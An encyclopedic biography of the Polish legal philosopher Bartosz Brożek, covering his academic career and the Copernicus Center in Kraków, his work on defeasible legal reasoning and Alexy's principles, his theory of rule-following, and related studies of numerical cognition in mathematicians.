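# Bartosz Brożek: career and work in legal philosophy, cognitive science and artificial intelligence

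## Education, academic posts and the Copernicus Center

Bartosz Brożek (born 17 June 1977 in Kraków) is a Polish legal philosopher and cognitive scientist. He is a professor of law at the Jagiellonian University in Kraków and has been its Vice-Rector for University Development since September 2024. He mainly studies legal thinking, including how lawyers argue, what it means for a rule to be binding, and how far psychology and neuroscience can help answer either question. With Marek Jakubiec, he has also written on whether a machine could be legally responsible for its actions.

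Brożek's official CV, on the Jagiellonian University's *University Development* page, lists research interests ranging from legal epistemology (the study of legal knowledge and how people acquire it) to mathematical cognition and the history of ideas. It puts his output at 25 research monographs, 28 edited volumes and more than 100 papers. He has also worked as an organiser, mostly at the Copernicus Center for Interdisciplinary Studies, a Kraków research institute he helped run from its early years and directed from 2019 to 2024.

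### Degrees in law and philosophy

Brożek began as a law student at the Jagiellonian University. In his first year he attended lectures by Jerzy Stelmach, a legal philosopher who later became his main co-author, and he liked them enough to take up philosophy as a second course of study the following year. In *Some Thoughts on Thinking*, an interview for the 25th anniversary of the Foundation for Polish Science, he told Anna Mateja that he had missed the deadline for submitting documents to the Jagiellonian's philosophy faculty. The Pontifical Academy of Theology, a Catholic institution in the same city, was more flexible, so he studied philosophy there.

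Some short biographies omit the Academy and place all his studies at the Jagiellonian. The Jagiellonian's own CV of him matches the interview, listing his master's degree and doctorate in philosophy under the Academy's later name, the Pontifical University of John Paul II. The order introducing the Copernicus Center's first rules, Jagiellonian University's *Zarządzenie nr 66 Rektora Uniwersytetu Jagiellońskiego* (2008), still uses the old name in October 2008, so he took both degrees before the change.

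To understand the rest of his dates, readers need some knowledge of the Polish academic system, which has more ranks than the British or American one. Above the doctorate is the habilitation, a further degree that a scholar earns with another substantial body of research. Above that is the title of professor, a state honour that the President of Poland confers and that brings no job with it. Universities decide separately on professorial posts, which a scholar can hold without the title. For instance, Jagiellonian University's *Uchwała nr 7/I/2019 Senatu Uniwersytetu Jagiellońskiego* (2019) allowed the rector to use a simplified procedure to promote people with a habilitation to the post of *profesor nadzwyczajny*, roughly an associate professor.

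| Year | Step | Conferred by |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Master's degree in law | Jagiellonian University |
| 2001 | Master's degree in philosophy | Pontifical Academy of Theology |
| 2003 | Doctorate in law | Jagiellonian University |
| 2007 | Doctorate in philosophy | Pontifical Academy of Theology |
| 2008 | Habilitation in law | Jagiellonian University |
| 2013 | Title of professor of legal sciences | President of Poland |
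| 2015 | Post of full professor | Jagiellonian University |

English has only "full professor" for both of the last two rows, so some profiles say he reached that rank in 2013 and others say 2015. The National Science Centre, Poland's public funder of basic research, gives both dates and links 2015 to his post in the Department of the Philosophy of Law and Legal Ethics. *Postanowienie Prezydenta Rzeczypospolitej Polskiej z dnia 25 czerwca 2013 r* (2013), published in the official gazette, Monitor Polski, confirms the 2013 date by listing him as one of three new professors of legal sciences. President Bronisław Komorowski made the decision when Brożek was 36.

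Brożek has worked at Jagiellonian University's Faculty of Law and Administration since 2003, the year he received his first doctorate. He held a Humboldt fellowship in 2005, and his habilitation thesis won the Prime Minister's award in 2009.

### Wszołek, Heller and cognitive science

At the Academy, Stanisław Wszołek, a priest who taught philosophy of language, supervised Brożek's master's thesis and doctorate. Brożek told Mateja that he learned a great deal from Wszołek, especially about "Anglo-Saxon" philosophy of language, the British and American tradition of approaching philosophical problems through the words used to state them. He now regards that tradition as an intellectual mistake, though one that a philosopher has to go through to get past.

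Elsewhere in the same conversation, Brożek criticises conceptual analysis. Its practitioners, he says, believe that ordinary language already encodes our knowledge of the world, so a legal philosopher of this school studies only the conceptual framework of legal language. He has much the same complaint about the neo-Thomists, modern followers of Thomas Aquinas, who see philosophy as a higher kind of knowledge whose results do not depend on the sciences. In his view, both groups ask and answer their questions inside their own system and so lose touch with reality. He proposes relating even the traditional problems of philosophy to current scientific findings, and accepts that this makes philosophy less autonomous.

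He thinks this leaves philosophers with work to do, because they can question premises that specialists have to take for granted. His example is the theory of declarations of intent, which deals with how a person's expressed will creates legal obligations in civil law. Civil lawyers know that centuries of tradition shaped the theory, but they are unlikely to ask whether it could be different. A philosopher can reject the theory and remain a philosopher, while a civil lawyer who rejected it would stop being a lawyer.

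Michał Heller, a cosmologist and Catholic priest, drew Brożek towards the sciences. Brożek began reading Heller's books on physics and cosmology during his time at the Academy, and he credits Heller with his turn to cognitive science, the joint study of the mind by psychology, neuroscience, philosophy, linguistics, computer science and anthropology. The move from cosmology to the study of the mind fits the interests of the scholars around Heller in Kraków. Their motto was "philosophy in science", and they applied it to evolutionary theory and neurobiology as well as to physics, according to Kwiatek (2012), in *Historia Centrum Kopernika Badań Interdyscyplinarnych w Krakowie*, a history of the Copernicus Center by a member of its staff.

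In the interview, Brożek uses a custody case to explain why a lawyer would need psychology. Under Polish family law, the judge must be guided by the good of the child. Courts have interpreted this as meaning proper conditions for the child's overall development, but somebody still has to say which conditions those are. Developmental psychologists study exactly this, and Brożek thinks that a judge who knows nothing of their work cannot find an adequate answer. The case supports the fairly modest claim that some legal standards refer to facts that legal texts do not supply. In his later work, Brożek took up the much bigger question of whether psychology should also change how lawyers understand rules and legal reasoning in general.

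### The founding of the Copernicus Center

The Center's origins go back to the 1970s and 1980s, when scientists and philosophers met every month in Kraków for interdisciplinary seminars. They first met at the residence of the archbishop, Karol Wojtyła (later Pope John Paul II), who had invited them. Some meetings drew more than two hundred people. The seminars led to a small research centre attached to the Academy, the Ośrodek Badań Interdyscyplinarnych (OBI). It took its name from a mistake on its official stamp because, as Heller remembers it, changing the name was easier than ordering another stamp.

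By 2007 the members of OBI wanted a larger, more formal organization, and Charles Harper of the John Templeton Foundation, an American philanthropy, supported them. A planning committee that included Heller and Wszołek settled on a joint unit of the two universities with its own funding. In March 2008 Heller won the Templeton Prize, worth £820,000, or more than $1.6 million, according to the announcement, *Michael Heller Wins 2008 Templeton Prize* (2008). He gave all the prize money to the new institute, which opened on 2 October 2008 with him as its first director. He asked Brożek to help him run it.

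Under the 2008 rules, the rectors of both universities supervised the Center. Each university had two seats on its council, the director had the fifth, and the chair had to come from the university that had not supplied the director. The Center also had to fund itself. Its listed fields were astronomy and cosmology, biology, philosophy, physics, the history of science, mathematics, theology, and the relations between theology and science. The list omitted law and psychology, but in practice the founders interpreted their remit more loosely. One of the first research groups studied the biological foundations of law and ethics and kept a blog called BioLAWgy.

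Ten years later, Jagiellonian University's *Regulamin Centrum Kopernika Badań Interdyscyplinarnych* (2018) made the Center a unit of the Jagiellonian alone, outside any faculty and supervised by the rector or a vice-rector whom the rector names. Its main purpose is now research on the borders of the natural sciences, the social sciences and the humanities, and theology is no longer mentioned. Its possible sources of income now include the university's budget. The council runs a competition for director, and the rector appoints the winner for four years. The rector of the Pontifical University still proposes two of the council's members, of whom there can be at most five. In April 2024, Wprost's *Polska nauka śladami Kopernika* (2024) still described the Center as bringing together scholars from both universities and from other Polish institutions.

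### Deputy director and director

Brożek was the Center's deputy director by 2011. That September, the Center began "The Limits of Scientific Explanations", a project for which the Templeton Foundation had approved $2 million, more than the prize that had paid for the Center. Heller was the project's scientific head and Brożek its managing director. One of its three research groups worked on physics and cosmology, and another on philosophy and theology. The third, "Mind and Normativity", led by Stelmach, was the closest to Brożek's own research. Its members looked for the biological basis of the mind's normative functions, roughly the capacities that let people follow rules and judge what they ought to do. To do this, they studied language, moral decision-making and the environment's influence on mental development, and they planned brain-imaging experiments.

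The grant allowed the Center to expand. It hired staff for accounting, public relations and publishing, and set up a media team with its own recording equipment. It also opened two websites, including a popular science site run with the Polish portal Interia. According to Kwiatek, every article on that site had tens of thousands of readers. He was writing fondly about his own employer, so the readership figure may be less reliable than the dates and job titles.

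Copernicus Center Press, the Center's imprint, published its first two books, both in English, in 2009. One was by Heller and the other was Brożek's *The Double Truth Controversy*. In 2011 the press published the first Polish translation of Newton's *Principia*.

Much of the Center's work is meant for people outside universities, and Brożek has been involved in most of it. He has co-organised the Copernicus Festival, an annual public science festival in Kraków, since it began in 2014. The Center organises it with the Copernicus Center Foundation, a supporting body, and with the publisher and the foundation of the weekly *Tygodnik Powszechny* (National Science Centre, 2025). Brożek has sat on the board of the Copernicus Center Foundation since 2010. The festival's theme in 2026 was complexity. For one day that May it moved into the Jagiellonian University's buildings, from ten in the morning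 until midnight, and the visitors' rules list the university as organiser and the Center as the unit acting for it (Copernicus Festival, 2026).

Brożek also started Copernicus College, which the National Science Centre calls the first Polish platform for massive open online courses (MOOCs). He was its first director, from 2016 to 2019. He was still deputy head of the Copernicus Center when Mateja interviewed him, in 2016 or soon after, and he became its director in 2019.

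During his directorship the Center acquired a research laboratory, the Copernicus Center Lab, headed by Mateusz Hohol, with whom Brożek has published on mathematical thinking. Jagiellonian University's *Copernicus Center Lab (CCL)* page lists abstract thinking and education, including mathematical skills, as one of the lab's two main fields. Brożek's profile on the website of the university's mathematical cognition laboratory, MCLL's *Bartosz Brożek*, lists two studies in which he, Hohol and other researchers compared professional mathematicians with other people. In the first (2016), the mathematicians differed from the others in how they associate numbers with positions in space. In the second (2020), they did not differ in two basic effects: people are generally slower to compare two numbers when the numbers are close together, and slower when they are large.

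### Vice-dean and vice-rector

Brożek was also vice-dean of the Faculty of Law and Administration from 2016 to 2024, and for five of those years he held the directorship as well. He sat on the supervisory board of Kraków airport from 2017 to 2019, and from 2020 to 2024 he headed the steering committee of the Future University Lab of Una Europa, an alliance of European universities. From 2021 he belonged to the group in charge of the Jagiellonian University's share of the Excellence Initiative, a programme that also funds the mathematical cognition laboratory.

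On 8 May 2024 the Jagiellonian University (2024) announced the six vice-rectors who would serve under its incoming rector, Piotr Jedynak, including Brożek as Vice-Rector for University Development. Jedynak had proposed the names, and an electoral college of 238 university members approved them. A vice-rector must be a full or associate professor with the Jagiellonian as main employer, and can serve at most two consecutive terms. Brożek's first term runs from 1 September 2024 to 2028. He succeeded Jarosław Górniak, who became Vice-Rector for International Relations. Brożek's time as vice-dean and as director of the Center also ended in 2024.

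The post is administrative. An undated Jagiellonian University list puts four units under the vice-rector for development: the vice-rector's own office, the public procurement office, the IT department, and a centre for innovation, technology transfer and university development. Some of these may have moved since. In 2024 Jedynak gave teaching, international relations, staff and finance, and the medical college to other vice-rectors, and research to the chemist Wojciech Macyk, which gives a rough idea of what the office now excludes.

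## Legal logic and argumentation: the work with Jerzy Stelmach

From about 2003 to 2010, Brożek mostly studied how lawyers reason and how much of that reasoning formal logic can capture. He wrote several of his books from these years with Jerzy Stelmach, whose lectures had led him to take up philosophy.

### Stelmach and the four methods

Stelmach, born in Kraków in 1954, is also a lawyer and philosopher. According to *Jerzy Stelmach*, a profile from the Conrad Festival, a literary festival in Kraków, he runs the Jagiellonian's Chair of Philosophy of Law and Legal Ethics, where Brożek has his post. He also collects art and has written a book about it. His field is hermeneutics, the theory of how people understand and interpret texts. His *Hermeneutical legal theory* is the entry on the subject in a Springer encyclopedia of legal and social philosophy.

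In 2004 Brożek and Stelmach published *Metody prawnicze* ("Legal Methods"). Springer published an English version, *Methods of Legal Reasoning*, in 2006. It describes four methods of legal thinking: logic, analysis, argumentation and hermeneutics. In the Polish edition, each method has its own chapter that can be read as a separate essay.

Lewandowski reviewed the Polish edition in *Metody prawnicze* (2004), published in the lawyers' journal *Palestra*. By his account, the logic chapter begins with the legal syllogism that Polish students learn in their first year, in which a general rule plus a fact gives a decision. It then covers special logics for obligations, actions and norms, and the paradoxes that arise in them. In one well-known case, Ross's paradox, the duty to post a letter implies a duty to post it or burn it, and burning the letter would apparently fulfil the second duty.

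The chapter on analysis covers two quite different kinds, linguistic and economic. Linguistic analysts privilege ordinary language and describe legal language using the theory of speech acts, which are utterances, such as promises, that do something by being said. Economic analysts use economic concepts to work out what the law is and what it ought to be.

Stelmach and Brożek present argumentation as a "third way" between strict formalism and reliance on intuition alone. They add their own theory of argumentation, with three groups of rules for legal discussion. General rules apply to any rational discussion, transition rules connect general discussion with legal discussion, and legal topoi are the stock arguments and principles that lawyers draw on.

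The hermeneutics chapter traces the field back to the interpretation of the Bible and classical texts. Some of the thinkers it covers treat understanding as a way of gaining knowledge, while others add that it is a form of existence. It is hard to see how a judge would apply the second idea as a method.

Stelmach and Brożek say that their four methods overlap and that the list is incomplete. Lewandowski suggested adding the theory of Leon Petrażycki, who explained law psychologically. He rated the book highly but warned that parts of it require some philosophy and logic. He also made two small corrections. Stelmach and Brożek write that two-valued logic has sixteen truth-functional connectives, but that counts only those that join two sentences. They also equate lying with saying something false. Lewandowski's counterexample is a man who wrongly believes that Poland won eight Olympic medals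 and, meaning to deceive, says ten, which is the right number.

Stelmach and Brożek later wrote about the economics of law (2007) with Wojciech Załuski, and about paradoxes in legal bioethics (2010) with Załuski and Marta Soniewicka, according to Załuski's page at the Jagiellonian University. The two also published a book on legal negotiation in 2010, followed by English and German versions.

### Defeasible reasoning

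Brożek's other 2004 book, *Defeasibility of Legal Reasoning*, addresses a weakness of the legal syllogism. Lawyers often draw a conclusion from a rule but have to withdraw it when they learn something new about the case. Philosophers call such reasoning defeasible. The English legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart introduced the term into legal philosophy in 1949 and applied it to legal concepts. Brożek applies it to rules. He calls a rule of the form "if A, then B" defeasible if there are situations in which A holds but B does not follow.

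His standard example, which also goes back to Hart, is a local ordinance that bans all vehicles from a public park. An ambulance is carrying a seriously injured person to hospital, and the shortest way is through the park. An ambulance is a vehicle, so by the syllogism it must stay out. Brożek (2012), in *Legal Rules and Principles*, calls this conclusion unjustified. Before dealing with it, he looks at a simpler conflict, in which a second rule lets trucks into the park. With V for "is a vehicle", T for "is a truck", E for "may enter the park" and t for one particular truck, the premises are:

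1. ∀x (Vx → ¬Ex): no vehicle may enter.
2. ∀x (Tx → Ex): every truck may enter.
3. ∀x (Tx → Vx): every truck is a vehicle.
4. Tt: t is a truck.

Premises 3 and 4 imply that t is a vehicle, so by premise 1 it may not enter. But premises 2 and 4 imply that t may enter. The four premises are therefore inconsistent, and adding more premises does not remove the contradiction. This is because classical logic is monotonic, which means that whatever follows from a set of premises still follows when the set grows.

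A lawyer can remove the contradiction only by changing the premises, for example by rewriting the first rule as ∀x ((Vx ∧ ¬Tx) → ¬Ex), which bans only vehicles that are not trucks. Classical logic offers no procedure for arriving at this new wording. Brożek considers supplementing it with the AGM theory of belief revision, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson. Under this theory, one adds a belief that conflicts with old ones by first removing whatever implies its negation, while losing as little as possible. In the park example, this means giving up rule 1 to make room for rule 2, but the theory does not supply the improved version of rule 1.

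Brożek instead changes only the arrow in both rules, replacing it with a weaker one, ⇒, the defeasible implication. Premise 3 keeps the ordinary arrow because it is about what the word "truck" means. The reasoning then has two levels. One builds every argument that the premises allow at the first level, and compares the arguments that conflict at the second.

Suppose a park warden knows only that t is a vehicle. The ban then supports an argument that t may not enter. When the warden learns that t is a truck, the truck rule supports a second argument, that t may enter. The two arguments attack each other because their conclusions are inconsistent. To decide between them, one ranks the rules behind them. The truck rule is more specific, so it is reasonable to rank it higher. The second argument therefore defeats the first, and t may enter. This logic is nonmonotonic because a conclusion that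 followed from the smaller set of premises no longer follows from the larger one.

The system is a simplified version of one that Henry Prakken and Giovanni Sartor developed. In the 2004 book, Brożek had examined Prakken's system alongside default logic, in which a rule applies as long as its conclusion is consistent with everything else known, and Reason-Based Logic, in which rules supply reasons to weigh. He later returned to defeasible logic in a proposal for an AI system.

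The outcome in the example depends on the ranking, which the logic does not provide. When two rules conflict, lawyers already have general maxims for ranking them, such as that the more specific rule prevails. The ambulance case is harder because no second rule lets it in. The argument for letting it through rests on the principle that the law should protect human life and health. To rank principles, Brożek turned to the German legal philosopher Robert Alexy.

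### Alexy and the habilitation thesis

Brożek's Humboldt fellowship gave him direct contact with Alexy, who hosted him in Kiel. Johannes Masing, of the Institute for Public Law, hosted him in Freiburg. The Humboldt Foundation, which pays for foreign researchers to work in Germany, lists him in its 2004 programme, with support starting on 1 January 2005. It also paid for the stay in Freiburg during which he wrote *Legal Rules and Principles*.

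The main result of these years was *Rationality and Discourse. Towards a Normative Model of Applying Law* (2007). In a review of the book, Morawski (2007) identifies it as Brożek's habilitation thesis, so it is the work that won the Prime Minister's award.

Brożek took from Alexy the idea that a legal decision is justified if it could result from a discussion that follows certain rules of rational argument. But he also saw that people can follow all the rules and still disagree on questions such as the death penalty or euthanasia, so the theory often gives no answer. Economic analysis does give answers, but some of them are appalling, since it would apparently justify slavery or torture if they turned out to be efficient. The American judge and economist of law Richard Posner called this the objection of moral monstrousness.

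Brożek's remedy was to apply the two theories in sequence. The rules of discussion first exclude morally inadmissible options, which should rule out slavery. Economic efficiency is then meant to determine the choice among the options that discussion leaves open.

Morawski, a legal theorist in Toruń, thought this too simple to be true. The plan works only if all the options that survive the first stage are morally equal, and they are not, because the rules of discussion exclude very few options. By Brożek's own account, both "serial killers should be punished by death" and "serial killers should not be punished by death" survive. An opponent of the death penalty will not accept choosing between them on economic grounds. This is a serious objection, and stricter rules would not answer it, because the more moral questions the first stage settles, the less Brożek needs the second. Morawski also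 denied that there was a gap to fill. Scientific disputes can be undecidable too, and the law has its own devices for reaching a decision, such as the burden of proof and the judge's duty to rule even when the law is unclear.

Morawski was just as sceptical about Brożek's treatment of analogy. When no provision covers a case, lawyers usually apply the most similar one. Brożek wanted to replace this "obscure, mysterious notion of similarity" with the weighing of principles. Morawski replied that most people can see that a cow is more like a horse than like a spider, and that weighing is a much vaguer idea than similarity.

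### Rules and principles

Alexy divides legal norms into two kinds. One either complies with a rule or does not, whereas a principle requires something "to the greatest extent possible". When two principles conflict, he compares them with what he calls the Weight Formula:

W₁,₂ = (I₁ × W₁ × R₁) / (I₂ × W₂ × R₂)

Here I₁ is how seriously acting on the second principle would interfere with the first, W₁ is the first principle's weight in the abstract, and R₁ is how reliable the factual assumptions behind the comparison are. The denominator has the same quantities for the second principle. A result above 1 means the first principle prevails in this case, though it may not in another.

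If there were no ordinance, Alexy would weigh the protection of life against the protection of the environment in the ambulance case. If life weighed more, he would turn the result into a new rule, that in these circumstances the ambulance may enter, and apply that rule by an ordinary syllogism. With the ordinance in force, the protection of life has to outweigh the protection of the environment together with two other principles, that people should follow rules made by a competent authority and that one should not depart from settled practice without good reason. If life still weighs more, Alexy both adds an exception to the ban and creates the new rule.

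Brożek keeps the Weight Formula but uses it only to rank arguments. One argument concludes from the ban that the ambulance should be kept out, and another concludes from the protection of life that it should be let in. If life outweighs everything on the other side, the second argument defeats the first, and no one has to rewrite the ban or invent a rule for a single case. Brożek's more basic objection is to Alexy's claim that one should not overestimate the difference between applying a rule by logic and weighing principles by arithmetic. Brożek calls this difference "devastating" to any formal theory of legal reasoning, because a formula for comparing weights does not derive a conclusion from premises.

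In this version, rules and principles begin to look alike, since both are defeasible and both serve as premises in arguments that other arguments may defeat. Rules still differ in having additional support from authority and settled practice. But one must already know that a norm is a rule before adding that support, so the support cannot be used to identify rules. By 2012 Brożek had concluded that the distinction between rules and principles is useful only for teaching.

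Morawski had objected to an earlier version of this model in 2007. He wrote that courts apply a rule directly, as an exception to a principle, rather than looking for the principle behind the rule and weighing it against another. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal often holds that an abstract principle cannot decide a matter that a specific norm regulates. Brożek's model is normative, so a mismatch with practice does not refute it. But he would still need to show how the extra step would help judges, who usually decide without it.

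Morawski's last criticism was of defeasible logic itself. Take the rules "vehicles may not enter" and "ambulances may enter". By ordinary logic, the second implies that whatever may not enter is not an ambulance, and together with the first this gives the absurd result that no vehicle is an ambulance. He argued that defeasible logic either allows such steps and produces nonsense, or forbids them and is a strange sort of logic. He added that after several decades logicians were still working on very simple examples. This second complaint has some merit, since Brożek was still using the park example in 2012.

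The first is easier to answer. In the system that Brożek sketches, a defeasible rule can be applied to a fact but cannot be reversed, and a rule that admits ambulances is indeed no evidence about what else is outside the gate. On whether this is still logic, Brożek replies to other critics in *Law and Defeasibility* (2014) that a logic can pass justification, and not only truth, from premises to conclusions, as nonmonotonic logic does. People use the rule "if x is a bird, x flies" although they know about penguins, because they cannot check every bird for every possible exception.

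In the same article he writes that nonmonotonic logic suits people with incomplete information, such as actual judges, while classical logic with belief revision suits Hercules, the ideal judge imagined by the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Brożek declines to call either approach better and says the choice depends on what a theorist wants to model. Two years earlier he had called defeasible logic superior to Alexy's classical solution.

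## From rules to the psychology of legal thinking

In his work on logic, Brożek took legal rules as given and asked how lawyers should reason with them. From about 2010 he asked where rules come from and what happens in people's minds when they follow one. He looked for answers in psychology, neuroscience and evolutionary theory, and he credits Heller with this change of direction.

### From imitation to rules

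His main book on the subject, *Rule-Following: From Imitation to the Normative Mind*, came out as an e-book in 2012 and in print in 2013. It is about normativity, the property by which rules prescribe what people ought to do rather than only describing what they do.

The background is a puzzle from Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations*. A teacher tells a pupil to keep adding 2, and the pupil gets as far as 1000 without a mistake. Then he writes 1004, 1008, 1012, and sincerely believes he is carrying on as before. His earlier answers do not settle which rule he was following, because they fit "add 2 up to 1000 and 4 after that" just as well as the rule the teacher meant. Looking into his mind would not help much either, because he could interpret any formula there in more than one way.

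Brożek (2012) concludes, in the spirit of Wittgenstein, that individual mental states cannot by themselves explain what rules are. Rule-following is a practice that a community shares, so the pupil is wrong because people who know how to add go on differently. But people need language to agree on anything, and language has rules of its own, so a community's first practices must have started with something simpler than an agreement on rules.

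Brożek's candidate is imitation, as his colleague and co-author Hohol (2013) explains in a friendly review, *O regułach w nowym świetle*. Imitation in this strict sense means copying both what someone is trying to achieve and how they do it. An animal that watches another crack a nut and then finds its own way to crack one has copied only the goal. Brożek relies here on the psychologist Michael Tomasello, who holds that only humans have both the ability and the inclination to imitate. Because people copy methods faithfully, each generation can improve on the work of the last, and culture accumulates.

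Brożek also cites a hypothesis from the work of Giacomo Rizzolatti and his colleagues that mirror neurons make imitation possible. Mirror neurons are nerve cells that fire both when an animal does something and when it sees another animal do it. The hypothesis is probably the weakest part of the argument, since neuroscientists disagree about what these cells do in humans. But the argument depends little on it, because people would still copy one another if other cells were responsible.

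People first learn by imitation what Brożek calls rudimentary rules. At this level, moral, linguistic and mathematical rules do not differ. When adults correct a toddler for grabbing a toy, using the wrong word or skipping a number, the toddler learns each time roughly that people here do it differently. People are often unaware that they are passing on rudimentary rules or deciding by them. The three kinds of rule become distinct only at the second level, that of abstract rules.

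In the rest of the book, Brożek applies this account to language, morality and mathematics. He argues that language grew out of social life and older mechanisms for controlling movement, whereas followers of Noam Chomsky see it as a separate system with its own rules. He accepts that morality has biological roots and that people make moral decisions largely by emotion, but he thinks that the patterns they copy from others matter at least as much.

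In his view, mathematics has three layers. Small children's brains already contain some simple mathematics, which he calls "embrained". People then use conceptual metaphors, an idea he takes from the linguist George Lakoff, to build more complicated "embodied" mathematics. The last layer is "embedded" mathematics, which each culture develops and hands down by imitation, and which makes the subject stable and cumulative.

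Brożek does not reject platonism, the view that mathematical objects exist independently of anyone's thinking, though a reader might expect him to conclude that people invented mathematics. He also stresses that mathematics works surprisingly well in the natural sciences. Copying could explain why mathematicians agree with one another, but it does not seem to explain why their equations fit the behaviour of planets. To make room for abstract rules, he adapts Karl Popper's division of reality into three worlds: physical things, mental states, and products of thought such as theories.

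Brożek received the 2018 National Science Centre Award in the arts, humanities and social sciences, worth 50,000 złoty, for this work on normativity. According to the National Science Centre (2018), the jury valued his original account of what makes law and other systems of rules normative, and his use of philosophical argument and findings from the cognitive and evolutionary sciences. Brożek described his approach as solving interesting and important problems with any tools available. In a longer version, which Szkurłat quoted on Radio Kraków, he added that researchers should not forget the limits of each method.

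### The gap between is and ought

If everything in *Rule-Following* is true, it would explain why people keep promises and disapprove of those who do not, but it would not obviously show that anyone ought to keep a promise. Philosophers call this separation between statements about what is and statements about what ought to be Hume's guillotine, after David Hume. The Austrian legal theorist Hans Kelsen used a similar separation to keep the study of law apart from the empirical sciences.

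In *Rule-Following*, Brożek wants to drop the old dispute between monists, who recognise only one realm, and dualists, who keep facts and norms apart. He says that following rules depends both on mental states with a biological basis and on social interaction. His account addresses how people come to follow rules, so it does not answer the objection.

He gave a fuller answer in the introduction to *Law and Mind* (2021), written with Jaap Hage, a legal philosopher at Maastricht University. The two edited the book, a survey of law and the cognitive sciences, with Nicole Vincent. In *Between Law and the Cognitive Sciences*, they reject dualism as too simple, and they also reject its opposite, reductionism. A reductionist might say that "one ought not to steal" means only that a thief will probably be punished.

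They suggest that norms can depend on facts without being facts. Legal obligations might supervene on empirical facts, meaning that the obligations cannot change unless some empirical fact changes too. Or some norms might presuppose facts. For instance, the rule that people can commit crimes only intentionally makes no sense unless people can act intentionally.

Brożek and Hage also try to make the gap look less important. Wittgenstein pointed out that people use language in countless ways, including jokes, prayers and guesses, so "is" and "ought" statements are only two among many. Even "ought" has several uses, meaning one thing in "one ought not to steal" and another in the advice that one ought to heat water to 100 degrees to kill the bacteria in it.

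The argument from presupposition shows how a psychologist could undermine a legal rule by finding that people lack an ability the rule presupposes. But the psychologist still could not say which rule should replace it. The argument from the variety of language is weaker, because finding other gaps does not close this one. Brożek and Hage do not call the distinction irrelevant. They also gave space to opponents in the same volume, where Carsten Heidemann defends the distinction against Hage and the last part consists of three "dissenting opinions".

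Critics have also accused Brożek of denying philosophy its autonomy. He told Mateja that this surprises him, though he grants that philosophers cannot ignore the sciences on questions that scientists also ask, such as how the mind works. He quotes the logician Andrzej Grzegorczyk, who compared neo-Thomism to "sucking your own paw".

But philosophers also think about thinking itself, asking what its limits are or why experiments and mathematics have described the world so successfully. Brożek considers this the more important part of philosophy, and it leaves philosophy a good deal of independence.

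### Hohol and the experiments on mathematicians

Mateusz Hohol, who reviewed *Rule-Following*, has a doctorate in philosophy and a habilitation in psychology. His Mathematical Cognition and Learning Lab profile lists him as an associate professor of psychology at the Jagiellonian University, the lab's founder and co-leader, and director of the Copernicus Center, a post Brożek held until 2024. He mostly studies how people process numbers and space. His books include *Foundations of Geometric Cognition* (2020).

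He wrote *Umysł matematyczny* ("The Mathematical Mind", 2015) with Brożek, on the same subject as the mathematics chapter in *Rule-Following*. Both were also part of a larger team that tested whether professional mathematicians process simple numbers differently from other people.

The first experiment examined the SNARC effect, short for "spatial-numerical association of response codes". People tend to respond faster to small numbers with the left hand and to large numbers with the right, even when the size of the number is irrelevant to the task. For *Professional mathematicians differ from controls in their spatial-numerical associations*, Cipora, Hohol and colleagues (2015) tested 44 doctoral students in their third year or later. Fourteen were mathematicians, 15 came from fields such as chemistry and telecommunications, where people use advanced mathematics as a tool (the team called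 them engineers), and 15 came from the humanities and social sciences.

The participants saw single digits on a screen and pressed one key for odd and another for even. Halfway through, the researchers swapped the keys, so each person responded to every digit with each hand. For each digit, the researchers subtracted the left hand's average response time from the right hand's. They calculated how much this difference changed as the digits got larger. A negative slope means the right hand gets faster relative to the left for larger digits, which is the SNARC effect.

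The slope was −8.46 milliseconds per unit in the humanities and social science group, or about 68 milliseconds between the digits 1 and 9. For the mathematicians it was −1.66, or about 13 milliseconds over the same range, which was not significantly different from zero. Cipora and colleagues suggest that mathematicians may think of numbers more abstractly or connect them with space more flexibly. They also consider that mathematicians may just be better at suppressing a habit that does not help with the task.

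The result is less firm than the paper's title suggests. The mathematicians differed significantly from the humanities and social science group but not from the engineers. The difference between the groups was no longer significant when the researchers used a standardised measure of the effect, or when they adjusted for intelligence scores, which were higher among the mathematicians. They argue, however, that adjusting for intelligence is not meaningful here because it did not correlate with the effect. The experiment included 14 mathematicians, nine of whom still had a negative slope, so it could easily have missed a small SNARC effect.

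For the second experiment, reported in *Professional mathematicians do not differ from others in the symbolic numerical distance*, Hohol, Willmes and colleagues (2020) tested the same 44 people plus 56 people from the general population. Participants had to say whether a digit was larger or smaller than 5. In the distance effect, people are slower on 4 than on 1 because 4 is closer to 5. In the size effect, they are slower on 9 than on 1, although both are the same distance from 5. The team excluded one mathematician and one engineer who got about half their answers wrong, probably because they had mixed up the keys in one half of the test.

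| Group | SNARC slope | Distance slope | Size slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematicians | −1.66 | −13.19 | 0.81 |
| Engineers | −4.82 | −12.43 | 1.68 |
| Humanities and social sciences | −8.46 | −10.21 | 0.37 |
| General population | – | −13.98 | 1.40 |

All slopes are in milliseconds per unit. The distance effect was clear in every group, and 91% of individuals showed it reliably. Only 29% reliably showed the size effect, while 11% showed the reverse and 60% showed neither. The groups did not differ significantly in either effect. In the team's Bayesian analysis, the data were about five times more likely if the groups had the same distance effect than if they differed, and nearly eight times more likely for the size effect.

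Hohol and colleagues used only single digits, and they warn that mathematicians might still differ on longer numbers or sets of dots. The general population group was mostly women while the other groups were mostly men, but the pattern was similar among men alone.

The team did not set out to test Brożek's theory of rules, and neither experiment isolated the "embrained" layer, because written digits are a cultural product. The results therefore don't clearly support his three layers, though they could be read as showing a basic sense of quantity that everyone shares and habits of using space that training can change.

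### Declarations of intent and Swiss franc loans

In 2016 Brożek began a project on law and neuroscience, funded by the Foundation for Polish Science's MISTRZ ("Master") programme. He and a group of civil lawyers studied the declarations of intent by which people enter into contracts. Textbooks assume that people make these declarations freely and rationally, after weighing the pros and cons. In the interview with Mateja, Brożek says that psychologists and neuroscientists now consider this view outdated, because people make most decisions unconsciously and under the influence of emotion.

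Brożek argues that people don't think through every detail of a contract, even when it is a mortgage and a lot of money is at stake. His example is the many Poles who borrowed in Swiss francs to buy homes and later protested about the contracts they had signed. He concludes from their stories that the needs people hope to satisfy with a contract usually dominate the decision. The example doesn't fully prove this, because a borrower can think hard about a loan and still misjudge the exchange-rate risk, for instance if the bank explained it badly.

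Civil lawyers already know that their model is unrealistic, and consumer law often lets people withdraw from a contract. Brożek wanted to know whether the theory itself should change. He did not expect radical change, because so much of civil law depends on the theory. One modest possibility was to distinguish several types of declaration, since buying bread is very different from signing a long-term loan agreement.

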